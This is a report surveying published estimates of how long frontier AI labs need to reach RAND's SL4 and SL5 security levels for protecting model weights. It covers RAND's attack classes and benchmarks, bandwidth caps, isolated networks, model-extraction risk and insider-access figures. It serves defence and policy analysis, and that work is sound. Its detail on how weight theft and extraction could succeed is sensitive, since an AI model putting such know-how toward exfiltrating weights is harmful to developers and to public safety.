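# How many years AI labs need to reach SL4 and SL5 weight security: the published estimates

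## What SL4 and SL5 require, and what a "years to reach" figure measures

SL1 to SL5 are security levels that rate how capable an attack an AI developer's systems can probably withstand when someone tries to steal a model. RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, published the scale in May 2024. The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, describe defences against state intelligence services, and several groups have since published estimates of how many years the leading AI labs would need to reach these levels. The estimates differ by years, and a good part of the difference comes from how each author interpreted the question.

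The scale concerns a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. The largest models' weights fill a file of a terabyte or more, which holds most of what the developer paid for. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and the research. Rebuilding such a model would require all of that. A thief who has copied the file needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND put the cost of computing in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, and a thief can perhaps infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The developer's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to a stolen copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

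### The five levels

RAND defined each level by the attacker it should stop. It sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind them, and matched each class to one security level.

| Level | Attack it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
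| SL2 | OC2: professional, opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee with access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state hacking and intelligence groups | About 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
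| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion |

Attackers in the top two classes, OC4 and OC5, can rely on the state for legal cover or to intercept communications. OC5 operations can also use access that a state has built up over decades. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. SL4 is therefore meant to stop a foreign intelligence service's routine operations, and SL5 a government that has made stealing one lab's model a national priority.

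An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable of those institutions. The SL5 definition is worded much more tentatively. Both definitions cover only most operations, so a lab at SL4 that attracts dozens of standard operations could still lose its weights to one of them.

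### What the top two benchmarks contain

RAND compiled a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it estimated to be the minimum required. The lists are cumulative, so SL5 includes everything in SL1 to SL4. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so labs receive no certificate when they reach a level.

The SL4 benchmark includes hardware-enforced limits on output rate. The machines that hold the weights sit in a protected setup whose physical connections to the outside, such as limited-bandwidth cables, carry so little data that copying the weights would take years. RAND's example is a yearly cap of 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second, so stealing the whole file would take twenty years. RAND advises developers to set a stricter limit by assuming an effective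 size at least ten times smaller, because a copy compressed to four bits per weight still performs decently and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. A tenfold reduction lowers the cap to about 160 bytes a second. The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

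Confidential computing, also on the SL4 list, protects the weights while they are in use. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected part of the chip. RAND requires this part to generate and keep the key itself, run only audited and signed code, release nothing except the model's answers, and resist physical attack. In 2024 no AI chip met the last condition, and RAND listed the measure with the words "when available". The gap had not closed by March 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) noted in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for part of this protection and that commercial designs do not account for physical attacks. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security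 Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed, and confidential computing ranked fourth in importance. It is debatable whether a lab without it could call itself SL4.

SL4 also requires four independent security layers, up from two at SL3. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after an attacker had completely broken all the others. Testers treat the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system. SL4 requires more layers because state services hold stocks of zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about) and can expect to get through several layers.

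SL5 requires eight layers and moves the weights to a network with no connection to the outside world. Data leaves it rarely, on small storage media, after several people have approved the transfer, and never more than 50 gigabytes a month in total. For a one-terabyte model, that is more data than SL4's example permits, but at SL5 people check each transfer and no cable leads out of the network. The lab must write all its software itself or get it from an extremely reliable source, for which RAND's example is the national security community. Hardware from outside needs continuous vetting and a recommendation from similarly reliable sources. Current practice is far from this standard. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail even SL4's software review, because they depend on so much other code.

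A model on an isolated network cannot answer customers. RAND proposed serving them from a sealed, tamper-proof device that holds the weights and can run or fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and Gekker and colleagues still listed one in July 2026 as something to design and build.

### Weights and algorithmic know-how

The published estimates concern weights. A lab's other major secret is its algorithmic know-how, the techniques and design knowledge that make its models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a separate RAND report from July 2026 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), explains why this know-how is harder to protect. Weights are one very large file that a lab can keep on a few servers, whereas know-how is spread over code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an important idea can be small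 enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a working model they can use immediately. A stolen training method helps with every later generation of models, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set up a parallel scale of five "insight" levels for protecting know-how. Its top level adds travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and possibly living quarters on site. Protecting know-how requires a suitable level of weight security plus further measures, so the years needed to reach SL5 for weights are at best a lower bound on the years needed to protect both to the same standard. A lab may also choose a lower level for know-how than for weights, as in their example of a lab that aims for level 4 on weights and level 2 on know-how.

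### Five things to ask of an estimate

"SL5 in five years" does not specify the lab's starting level, what counts as reaching SL5, whether the lab keeps serving the model to customers over the internet, how much effort everyone involved makes, or whether the number is a forecast, a target or an illustration.

Outsiders mostly have to guess a lab's starting level because labs keep the details of their defences private. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, states that current best practice at frontier labs does not reach SL5. That leaves every lower level possible. The starting level matters because cost and effort rise steeply from one level to the next, so a lab that went from SL2 to SL3 in a year has learned little about how long the step from SL4 to SL5 will take. The time needed also depends on the order of the work. RAND generally recommends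 climbing one level at a time, but suggests that a lab that must cover several levels within a few years begin the slowest SL5 items while it is still finishing SL3.

Estimates differ even more in what they count as reaching SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Sella Nevo aims at what he calls optionality, which means having the tools ready to raise security to SL5 quickly if needed, without running at SL5 in the meantime. His plan also includes small pilot sites that can run a finished model but not train one, followed by full-scale SL5 facilities. An author could fairly describe any of the three as reaching SL5, though they may be years apart. The SL5 Task Force, an industry group whose draft standard Thiergart and colleagues wrote, also aims at optionality and allows up to six more months for switching SL5 on. The most demanding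 definition requires a lab to do all its frontier work at SL5: training, research, internal use and serving the public. A first secure site falls well short of that because it protects only models that have no copies elsewhere. RAND warns that a single copy with weaker security is enough to undo otherwise comprehensive protection.

The number of years may depend most on whether a lab serves its model to customers over the internet. RAND wrote in 2024 that protecting internet-connected models against the most capable attackers was not feasible at the time. Thiergart and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their isolated network is for developing, training and internally using models. The main user they have in mind is a lab close to automating its own AI research, which would earn more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. Such internal use requires isolated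 buildings and vetted staff, and much of that is known technology, but selling access to the same model to the public at SL5 also requires a device that nobody has yet built.

Effort covers both money and willingness to put up with inconvenience. It ranges from a company improving its security as far as competition with other labs allows to Nevo's programme, which the White House would coordinate and whose full-scale facilities alone would cost tens of billions of dollars. An estimate for Nevo's programme can't be applied to such a company. Money also shortens some tasks more than others. According to Thiergart and colleagues, security features in chips take years to develop, and a lab has to approach the manufacturer while the design can still be changed. An estimate that depends on new hardware can't be shorter than these lead times, however determined the lab is.

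The published estimates include a forecast, a target and an illustration. The Institute for Security and Technology forecasts that, on the default path, labs will probably not have SL5 before AI can automate AI research, but it gives no number of years. The Task Force's date of 2028 or 2029 is a target for when the group wants the option to exist. RAND's "e.g., five years" is an illustration of how long the critical measures might take. Neither of the last two figures includes the odds that a lab will get there by then.

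## The RAND interview study and its five-year figure

The five-year figure comes from a study of how attackers could steal model weights and which defences would stop them. Lead author Sella Nevo and his colleagues at RAND worked on it for more than a year with the company Pattern Labs. They gave far less attention to how long the defences would take to build and published no method for estimating it.

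### Interviews, scores and workshops

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and four more had previously worked at such companies, so more than half of the experts had experience inside an AI lab. Another six were government security specialists, six were prominent in the information security industry, and two were experts on insider threats. The report's conclusion puts the total at 31, but the groups in the method chapter add up to 32. Information about the top attackers was harder to get, and many of the national security experts said that the public never learns of most of the top state operations they know about.

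The report's appendix lists the questions for the first interviews. They cover ways of stealing weights, real examples, which measures labs should prioritize, and how much those measures would cost and reduce productivity. None of the questions is about how long a measure would take. The conversations often went beyond the list, so some experts may have given durations anyway, but RAND reported none.

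The team compiled a list of 38 ways to get at the weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins, and included mainly attacks that there was evidence someone had carried out. For each attack, the experts rated from 1 (low) to 5 (high) how feasible it would be for each of the five attacker classes to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. After a first round, the team showed the experts the provisional scores and asked for corrections, then held workshops where the experts could debate the scores in person.

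Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. The published scores are therefore what the team called a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not calculated averages. The team disregarded opinions contradicted by documented attacks.

The scores then helped the team decide which defences belong to which level. A measure against an attack goes into the lowest level whose matching attacker class scored above 1 for that attack. Eight of the attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a lab needs defences against them only from SL4 upwards. The team adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts and ended up with 167 measures, according to Nevo in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). This work defined the security levels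 but did not estimate how many years labs need to reach them.

### The sentence with the five years

The five-year figure appears in the report's summary, which the .epub edition leaves out. RAND wrote there that the "development, implementation, and deployment of critical security measures" against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". In the conclusion, RAND says only that some of the efforts needed for SL5 may require years.

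The RAND interview study uses the word "may", so it describes a long build only as possible. It introduces five years with "e.g.", as one example of a significant time, and three or eight years would fit the sentence just as well. It gives no range. Nevo later proposed a sprint of two to three years, so he evidently didn't regard five as a minimum.

The sentence covers only "critical" measures, which may be fewer than the whole SL5 benchmark. But it includes every stage up to deployment, so a lab that had only a working prototype after five years would be behind schedule. The five years begin when somebody starts the work in earnest, and RAND added that it was unclear whether this would happen without someone pressing for it ("proactive solicitation"). RAND used the figure to argue for an early start and recommended beginning three kinds of work soon.

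One was to limit the physical bandwidth between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world. The hard part is getting researchers' tools to work over such a slow connection. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo described a setup in which a researcher sends code to a secure server, where it can do anything with the weights, but only about 100 bits a second can come back. He argued that people can't take in more than that anyway. Today's tools send much more, because they return a chart as an image file when they could send the few numbers behind it and let the researcher's computer draw it. At 100 bits a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 2,500 years over one such connection, or 25 years over a hundred. A lab would have to rebuild much of its software before its researchers could work this way.

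Another was to develop the sealed device for running models. The authors compared it to a hardware security module, which stores cryptographic keys. Such a module will sign or decrypt something with a key on request, but it will not hand over the key. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites have long protected their most important keys in a similar way. A key is tiny, though, while a frontier model fills terabytes and runs on many chips at once. RAND listed design questions that nobody had answered in 2024:

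- how much freedom to leave developers to change the model's internal structure
- whether one device may copy the weights to another when demand rises
- whether and how the chips should keep their weights in step during training
- how to stop an attacker from working out the weights from the model's answers or from the results of fine-tuning

The last kind of work was setting up completely isolated networks for training and research. This changes how people work and how a lab builds its data centres, but it requires no new device. Under the SL5 benchmark, armed guards protect the site at all times and nobody may use the system alone. Inspectors check every device frequently, for example weekly, for drill holes and swapped cables. If the system breaks down, engineers may not connect an outside device to find the fault, even while the model is offline.

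RAND did not divide the five years among these three projects. The sealed device looks like it would take the longest, because it was the only one with no existing version to copy. A lab that stopped selling access to its best model might therefore finish sooner.

### What labs could do in about a year

The summary gives a second time estimate, for a list of urgent priorities. RAND judged most of them feasible "within about a year" if a lab gave them priority, and noted that frontier labs had not yet fully carried them out. RAND recommends that a lab write a security plan aimed at weight theft, gather all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, and cut the number of people with access. The lab should also harden the software through which people use the weights, set up an insider-threat programme, and build several layers of defence. An outside red team able to imitate the relevant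 attackers should then test the result. The last item is confidential computing, which RAND marked as harder than the others.

Nevo used a calculation to explain why access is so high on the list. Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees with full access to the weights and is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak them. If the risks are independent, the chance that none does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that even at the labs he thought took security most seriously, hundreds of people had access. The SL3 benchmark allows 20 people to make copies and 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network. Another 100 may run their own code on the weights if the system limits the output.

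These are mostly SL2 and SL3 measures, apart from confidential computing, which belongs to SL4. A lab's management can order nearly all of them without waiting for a chip maker or a new building. Completing the list would not bring a lab to SL3, whose benchmark includes many other items, such as regular sweeps of the premises for hidden devices and a security team of at least two dozen people. The one-year figure is therefore weak evidence of how long the later steps take, and the two figures are not a sound basis for calculating how many years a lab needs per level.

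### Why SL5 was "currently not possible"

RAND stated that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that a lab would probably need help from the national security community to put all the measures in place. Yet RAND had excluded from the benchmark any measure that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. These statements are compatible because, although no lab could buy the necessary products in 2024, RAND believed that engineers could develop them using principles they already understood.

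Such a rule excludes techniques like homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. This would be an ideal protection for weights, but Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that it slows the calculation enormously and doesn't yet work for large networks. The benchmark relies instead on confidential computing, which at least one AI chip already supported in some form.

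The restriction makes it reasonable to give an estimate in years, because engineers can plan development projects, unlike discoveries. However, treating all of SL5 as ordinary engineering would be too optimistic.

Stopping an attacker from working out a model's weights from its answers is close to a research problem. The sealed device doesn't solve it, because the attacker uses the model in the permitted way.

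Nevo said in the interview that he takes this attack, known as model extraction, seriously because an attacker might be able to collect enough of a model's answers to attempt it. The best argument against it is that a model contains far more information than an attacker can see in its answers. Nevo gave the example of a model of 10 trillion bits. Models still work reasonably well with four of every sixteen bits, and many consist of several specialised parts, of which one in eight might be enough for a particular purpose, so the attacker might need only about 310 billion bits. He reckoned that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits of answers a day in 2024, so an attacker who secretly made a significant share of its queries could collect that much in a couple of months. Nobody has shown how to turn that output back into a full set of weights. The experts' opinions on how hard this would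 be ranged from trivial to mathematically impossible, and Nevo thought it plausible that someone would find a method within a few years. A lab that had met the SL5 benchmark would then need a further defence, which would lengthen its schedule.

### SL4 has no figure of its own

RAND gave no number of years for SL4. Its five-year figure concerns defending against the most capable attackers, which suggests SL5. But RAND's examples include bandwidth limits, which are already part of the SL4 benchmark, so at least some of the work needed for SL4 is also slow.

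Several other SL4 measures depend on suppliers. The authors suspected that cloud providers' standard service could not offer the physically separate setup that the weights need, though a more specialised service might. Every connection to the setup has to pass through simple, special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. The lab also needs an audit of the source code for all its hardware, and the authors named network cards and AI chips as a particularly large gap. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the firmware of these chips, the built-in software that operates them, usually goes unaudited. A lab can press a chip maker for an audit but needs the maker's cooperation to carry one out.

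RAND was more optimistic about confidential computing, which it called feasible in the near term, and almost all the experts considered it valuable. In mid-2024 it was still not ready for production, and Nevo described NVIDIA's H100 as the only AI chip that supported it.

Staff may be another bottleneck. The benchmark calls for a security team of about 100 people. At least ten of them should have first-hand experience with state hacking groups, and a significant number should be able to find important zero-days. Other SL4 measures are quick by comparison, such as banning phones near the weights or imposing a 24-hour delay before changes to the code that guards them take effect.

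Because some items are quick and others slow, RAND advises starting the slowest measures of the higher levels early. If a hypothetical lab needed two years for the lower levels and five for the sealed device, it would finish in seven years by doing one after the other, and in five by starting both at once. Starting early saves time whenever a slow item doesn't depend on the earlier work.

### Experts who disagreed about the finish line

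The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed about what would work at all for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, while others claimed no system could be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation.

The five-year figure is useful only to someone who accepts the SL5 benchmark, or something close to it, as the right target. If the optimists are right, a lab that reaches SL3 needs no more time to get real protection against top states. The pessimists think no number of years is enough, and an average of the two views would be meaningless.

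In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo rejected both the optimistic and the pessimistic extremes. He described the optimistic view as the belief that standard industry practice is sufficient, and said known break-ins had already disproved it. But the report places industry best practice at SL2, so break-ins at companies with good ordinary security don't settle whether the stronger defence of SL3 would hold. Against the pessimists, he said that states have wanted certain secrets and failed to get them. This is a fair reply to the claim that defence is impossible, but he said he was hugely uncertain whether an organisation can achieve it while also doing its normal work.

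The experts also disagreed about individual measures, especially those that would hurt productivity. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They agreed more about which measures belong on each list than about which ones contribute most to security. The study gives no agreed answer on which slow measures a lab in a hurry could safely leave out.

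### How the figure spread

The five-year figure is probably older than the final report of May 2024. Nevo and four colleagues published a short interim report in 2023. Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, gave a talk about the interim report in February 2024 and credited RAND with an estimate of "as long as five years" for some of the research and development. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the interim report contained the number, because Ladish had also spoken to the authors, and the text, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), appeared about five months after the talk. If the interim report did contain the number, the authors kept it unchanged in the final report, as one would expect of a round figure chosen for illustration.

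Press coverage of the interim report did not always include the five-year figure. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported the catalogue of attacks, which then had about 40 entries, but not how long the defences would take. Nevo said in the article that models could plausibly matter for national security within two years. If he was right, a five-year programme that began at the same time would have finished about three years too late.

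After the final report came out, later accounts began to drop the qualifications. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, based on a conversation with Nevo and his co-author Dan Lahav, reported that the necessary measures "could take five years to implement". This keeps the uncertainty of "may" but omits "e.g.", so the example reads like an estimate. Ladish's earlier phrase, "as long as", had made five years sound like an upper limit. An automatically generated summary beneath his talk applied the five years to achieving SL5 as a whole, although RAND had written only about critical measures.

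## What former lab staff have said

Jeffrey Ladish, whose talk brought the five-year figure to a wider audience, had helped defend an AI lab. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote about weight security four months after the talk. Both could perhaps have checked the figure against their experience, but neither worked out his own number of years for SL4 or SL5. They did say how secure they thought the labs were at the time, what the work would cost and which parts of it couldn't wait.

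### Ladish on the starting level, the time and the cost

Ladish left Anthropic in 2022. While he was there, he and Ben Mann were the whole security team, and both did the job part-time. The team had grown to a few dozen people by February 2024, when he gave the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, and he noted in the published text that he was describing Anthropic from the outside. His first-hand experience was of a lab building its defences almost from nothing, long before it had anything like the 100 security staff of the SL4 benchmark.

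In the talk, he gave an "informed guess" that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In episode 30 of the podcast AXRP (2024), recorded that spring, he said this was his sense from talking to people. He also expected SL3 within the year, apparently with Anthropic in mind.

He had no estimate of his own for the time to SL5. He repeated RAND's estimate of five years, but told the audience that he didn't have "an informed enough view to know if this is true". He hoped it was wrong, and suggested that a good roadmap might speed up the research.

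Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Ladish how much of the gap labs could close with existing methods. Ladish's "pretty wild guess" was that Google's best security people could supply perhaps 70 percent of what a lab needs, and the other 30 percent would take new research and development. He guessed that security staff from an ordinary company would get the lab only about 20 percent of the way. He thought engineers already knew how to do this kind of research, but he wasn't sure that anyone could solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend.

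These shares don't show how many years the work would take. A single project of new work, such as the special security hardware for weights that Ladish gave as an example, could take longer than everything in the 70 percent. But if he was roughly right, a lab's speed depends heavily on whom it can hire. He told AXRP that SL5 takes a lot of money, and that the company also has to find people with the right expertise and be able to recognise them.

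Ladish guessed that security would cost about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, but warned that the guess was not well calibrated. A competitor with the same budget and no security spending would then have 50% more for research and products. Ladish called this a tragedy of the commons. A lab's own losses from a theft are also limited. He thought OpenAI would survive the theft of GPT-4's weights because it would go on to train the next model. Filan added that OpenAI might lose no revenue at all if the thief were North Korea, where it had no customers.

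Ladish concluded that commercial incentives might lead labs to reach SL3, and perhaps some of them to reach SL4, but were very unlikely to lead any lab to reach SL5. His SL4 was slightly easier to reach than RAND's. It required protection against weaker states and against strong states for which the lab is a low-priority target, while RAND's requires protection against most standard operations by the leading groups. His argument supports RAND's doubt that anyone would start the slow work on SL5 without being pressed to.

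### Aschenbrenner on what has to start early

Aschenbrenner spent about a year at OpenAI, which fired him two months before his essay came out in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). He was a researcher on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Security wasn't his job, but he wrote an internal memo that called OpenAI's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* (Transformer) covers his later account, in which the company told him that taking the matter to the board was a reason for his dismissal. OpenAI also alleged that he had shared a document containing sensitive information, which he denies. He could see how colleagues handled secrets day to day, but he left in a dispute over security, which is a reason to treat his harsher descriptions with some caution.

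In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that weight security "takes years of preparation and practice to get right" and that the infrastructure "probably takes many years of lead times". Part of the delay would come from hardware, since he expected labs to need new encryption features in chips and a radically different design for their computing clusters. Companies were already planning the giant data centres where he expected them to train AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and he wanted them to plan the security at the same time. The rest of the delay would come from practice, because a lab has to build a defence, let skilled attackers break it, repair it and repeat the cycle. RAND's examples of slow work were all things to build, so the need for practice is a separate reason to expect a long programme.

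His target was also demanding. He wanted data centres on isolated networks with the physical protection of a secure military base, and all research staff working in rooms built for handling classified information. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran. The same protection would apply to the data centres that run finished models, because he expected labs to use them for automated AI research. His "many years" covers this whole programme, which leaves no room for serving customers over the internet, so it doesn't contradict a shorter estimate for one secure site.

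Aschenbrenner gave no figure, but he presumably had something like three or four years in mind. He thought AGI might be three to four years away and concluded that the crash effort had to begin immediately. He would have seen less urgency if he had expected the work to take one year, and an immediate start would have been too late if he had expected it to take eight. The implied figure comes from his forecast of AI progress, and he offered no schedule of security work to support it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, also in June 2024, he made the same argument with AGI in 2027 as the deadline and said only that securing the weights would "take a while".

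Aschenbrenner also wrote in the chapter that if the effort started late, a country on the verge of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would still be years away from adequate security. It could press ahead and let China copy the result, or stop until the crash programme was finished and risk losing its lead. He added that strict measures imposed all at once would slow research more than measures introduced step by step.

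In *IV. The Project*, a later chapter, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He wrote that the government would badly need "those couple years" for the security crash programme and for merging the labs. The phrase refers to the time the government would gain by acting before the last moment, and he didn't say that two years would be enough. He didn't expect a company acting alone to succeed on any schedule. He cited an unnamed senior security expert, who estimated that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still take the weights if they were its first priority.

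Aschenbrenner was more hopeful about the near term. He believed China was not yet making its most extreme efforts, so American labs only had to stay ahead of the espionage they faced at the time. Private companies could probably stop ordinary economic espionage by copying secretive hedge funds, or by protecting their secrets as well as Google protects customer data, and then tighten security over the next couple of years with the government's help. This gives a lab useful goals long before SL5, but the lab won't know when a foreign intelligence service has decided to try harder.

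Aschenbrenner also gives a figure of "12-24 months" in the chapter, but that is how soon he expected the labs to leak their most important algorithmic know-how, not an estimate of how long it takes to secure weights.

The government project had not appeared by May 2026, when Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's predictions and found that the labs had not merged and that Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. If the lead times are as long as Aschenbrenner believed, each year without a crash effort delays the finish by about a year, less any progress the labs have made in the meantime.

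### How independent these judgements are of RAND's

Ladish's five-year estimate comes from RAND, so it doesn't independently confirm RAND's figure. He said in the talk that conversations with the study's authors had influenced his thinking a lot, and on AXRP he said that most people can probably do no better than read the RAND report. His guesses about cost and the share of new research are his own, but they rely on RAND's account of what SL5 requires.

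It is less clear whether Aschenbrenner's "many years" draws on RAND's work. He cited no duration from RAND and based his urgency on his own AGI forecast. But he called RAND's report the best public resource on weight security and admitted that he couldn't give a proper account of the requirements himself. Although his essay appeared only days after RAND's final report, the interim report had been public since 2023 and may have influenced his estimate.

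Lab staff influenced RAND as well. More than half of RAND's experts had worked at frontier AI companies, and those it thanked by name include Jason Clinton, the head of Anthropic's security team, and Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. Treating RAND and the former employees as separate sources may therefore count some of the same opinions twice.

Other former staff have said little about how many years labs need. In early 2025, Miles Brundage, also formerly of OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that labs can protect weights against sophisticated states at an acceptable cost, but he gave no number of years. He wrote that nobody really knows how quickly weight security gets cheaper with experience, and that labs should find out through research and pilot projects. He, too, thanked Nevo and Clinton for their comments. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote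 the AI 2027 scenario, whose dates come from a forecasting exercise.

Ladish and Aschenbrenner disagreed about the labs' starting level. Aschenbrenner wrote that labs could barely keep out "scriptkiddies", amateurs who run other people's hacking tools, which would place them at about SL1. Ladish had put most of them one or two levels higher a few months before. They knew different labs, and Aschenbrenner was writing to alarm his readers, so both may have been partly right. But since two recent insiders differed this much, an estimate that starts from "current security" has a large uncertainty.

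### What a lab's own staff cannot see

Ladish explained why working inside a lab isn't enough to tell someone how secure it is. Engineers who keep servers running can track how often the servers fail, but security engineers have no such measure because a skilled intruder leaves no sign. At Anthropic, he kept adding controls and wondering whether they worked. He compared leaked lists of the US National Security Agency's targets with publicly known break-ins and found that many victims were missing from the public record. Some had evidently never noticed the intrusion. He felt he understood ransomware gangs, who announce themselves to collect a ransom, much better than he understood state hackers.

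His judgement is therefore more useful on SL2 and SL3, where the attackers are mostly criminals, than on SL4 and SL5. He told AXRP that he couldn't point to any organisation that was clearly at SL5. He thought some defence companies and intelligence agencies were probably at SL4, and a few might be at SL5. Without a known example, nobody can look up how long another organisation took to reach SL5.

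Neither Ladish nor Aschenbrenner described having built an isolated training network, fitted bandwidth limits to a working cluster, or done similar work. A former employee who had done so could at least say how long that one job took.

### Security work since 2024

Both accounts are also old, and labs have since spent much more on security. Ladish expected SL3 within the year. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter internal standard, ASL-3, which includes protecting the weights against non-state attackers. ASL-3 belongs to Anthropic's own scale, but it covers much the same attackers as RAND's SL3. If the two are treated as roughly equivalent, Ladish was about five months too optimistic.

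*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, puts the security of frontier labs at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4 because the company lets only approved programs run on its systems and limits outgoing data, although it enforces that limit in the network and SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. The essay also lists embarrassing lapses. In April 2026, an unauthorised group got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The group could use the model, and the essay mentions no theft of its weights, but a lab securely at SL3 should be able to keep such people out.

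If Ladish's guess and the 2026 rating are both correct, the labs took more than two years to move up at most one level. They were competing with one another and did not make the crash effort that Aschenbrenner wanted, so a determined programme might go faster. But they were still at levels where a company can do most of the work itself, so higher levels might take longer.

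## Polls of security professionals and the AI 2027 forecast

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that a leading US lab will reach SL4 around the middle of 2027 and SL5 by the end of that year. RAND and the former lab staff gave no date for either level. The forecast supplements *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that follows a fictional US company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI takes over more and more AI research. Romeo Dean, a co-author of the scenario, wrote the security forecast for the ending in which the two countries race each other. He based several of his estimates partly on anonymous polls of security professionals at two workshops.

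### From SL2 to SL5 in three years

Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 in December 2024. He assumed that about 1,000 employees could work with the weights in their daily research, which left the labs too exposed to a bribed or disgruntled insider. He thought Google, a more established company, might already have been at SL3. Ladish had guessed ten months earlier that most labs were between SL2 and SL3.

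AI 2027 forecasts little change in weight security in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek was publishing models not far behind the best American ones, so US labs had less reason to guard their own and more to gain from giving researchers broad access. In its scenario for 2026, AI begins to speed up AI research noticeably, and a lead of about six months over China becomes worth protecting. The labs then reach SL3, mainly by restricting the fast internet connections that lead out of their data centres.

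China steals the best US model in early 2027 all the same. OpenBrain responds by moving to SL4, the US government learns of the theft within a month, and a joint top-priority effort brings security to SL5 in December. Dean also scored both companies on a continuous version of the scale:

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain (US) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
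| DeepCent (China) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Size of the weights (terabytes) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

He described the move from SL3 to SL5 as taking about 12 months, but his scores suggest it would take longer. A straight line between the scores for 2025 and 2026 reaches 3 in mid-2026, about 18 months before SL5. The 12 months fit better as the time from the start of the emergency effort to SL5, which is how he derived them.

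In the AI 2027 forecast, China finishes securing its model weights a few months before the United States, despite starting with almost no security. It brings its AI companies together from mid-2026 and moves their work to a single site, while American data centres stay scattered. How long a lab needs therefore depends on how many sites it has to secure.

Dean's 12-month estimate assumes that the government treats the work as a top priority and that AI becomes superhuman at security during the year. He thought private companies would probably need the government's support and resources. He had already counted superhuman AI and the growing size of the weights as advantages for the defence when he arrived at this figure.

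His separate forecast for algorithmic know-how gives two slightly different dates. His table puts OpenBrain at the top level in December 2027, but his text puts it there in 2028, after about three to six more months of relocating researchers and isolating their networks.

### The workshop polls

The larger of the two polls took place on 16 November 2024 at a workshop at FAR.Labs, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Dean gives a sample size of 30, and 27 people (90 percent) answered each of these questions.

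| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
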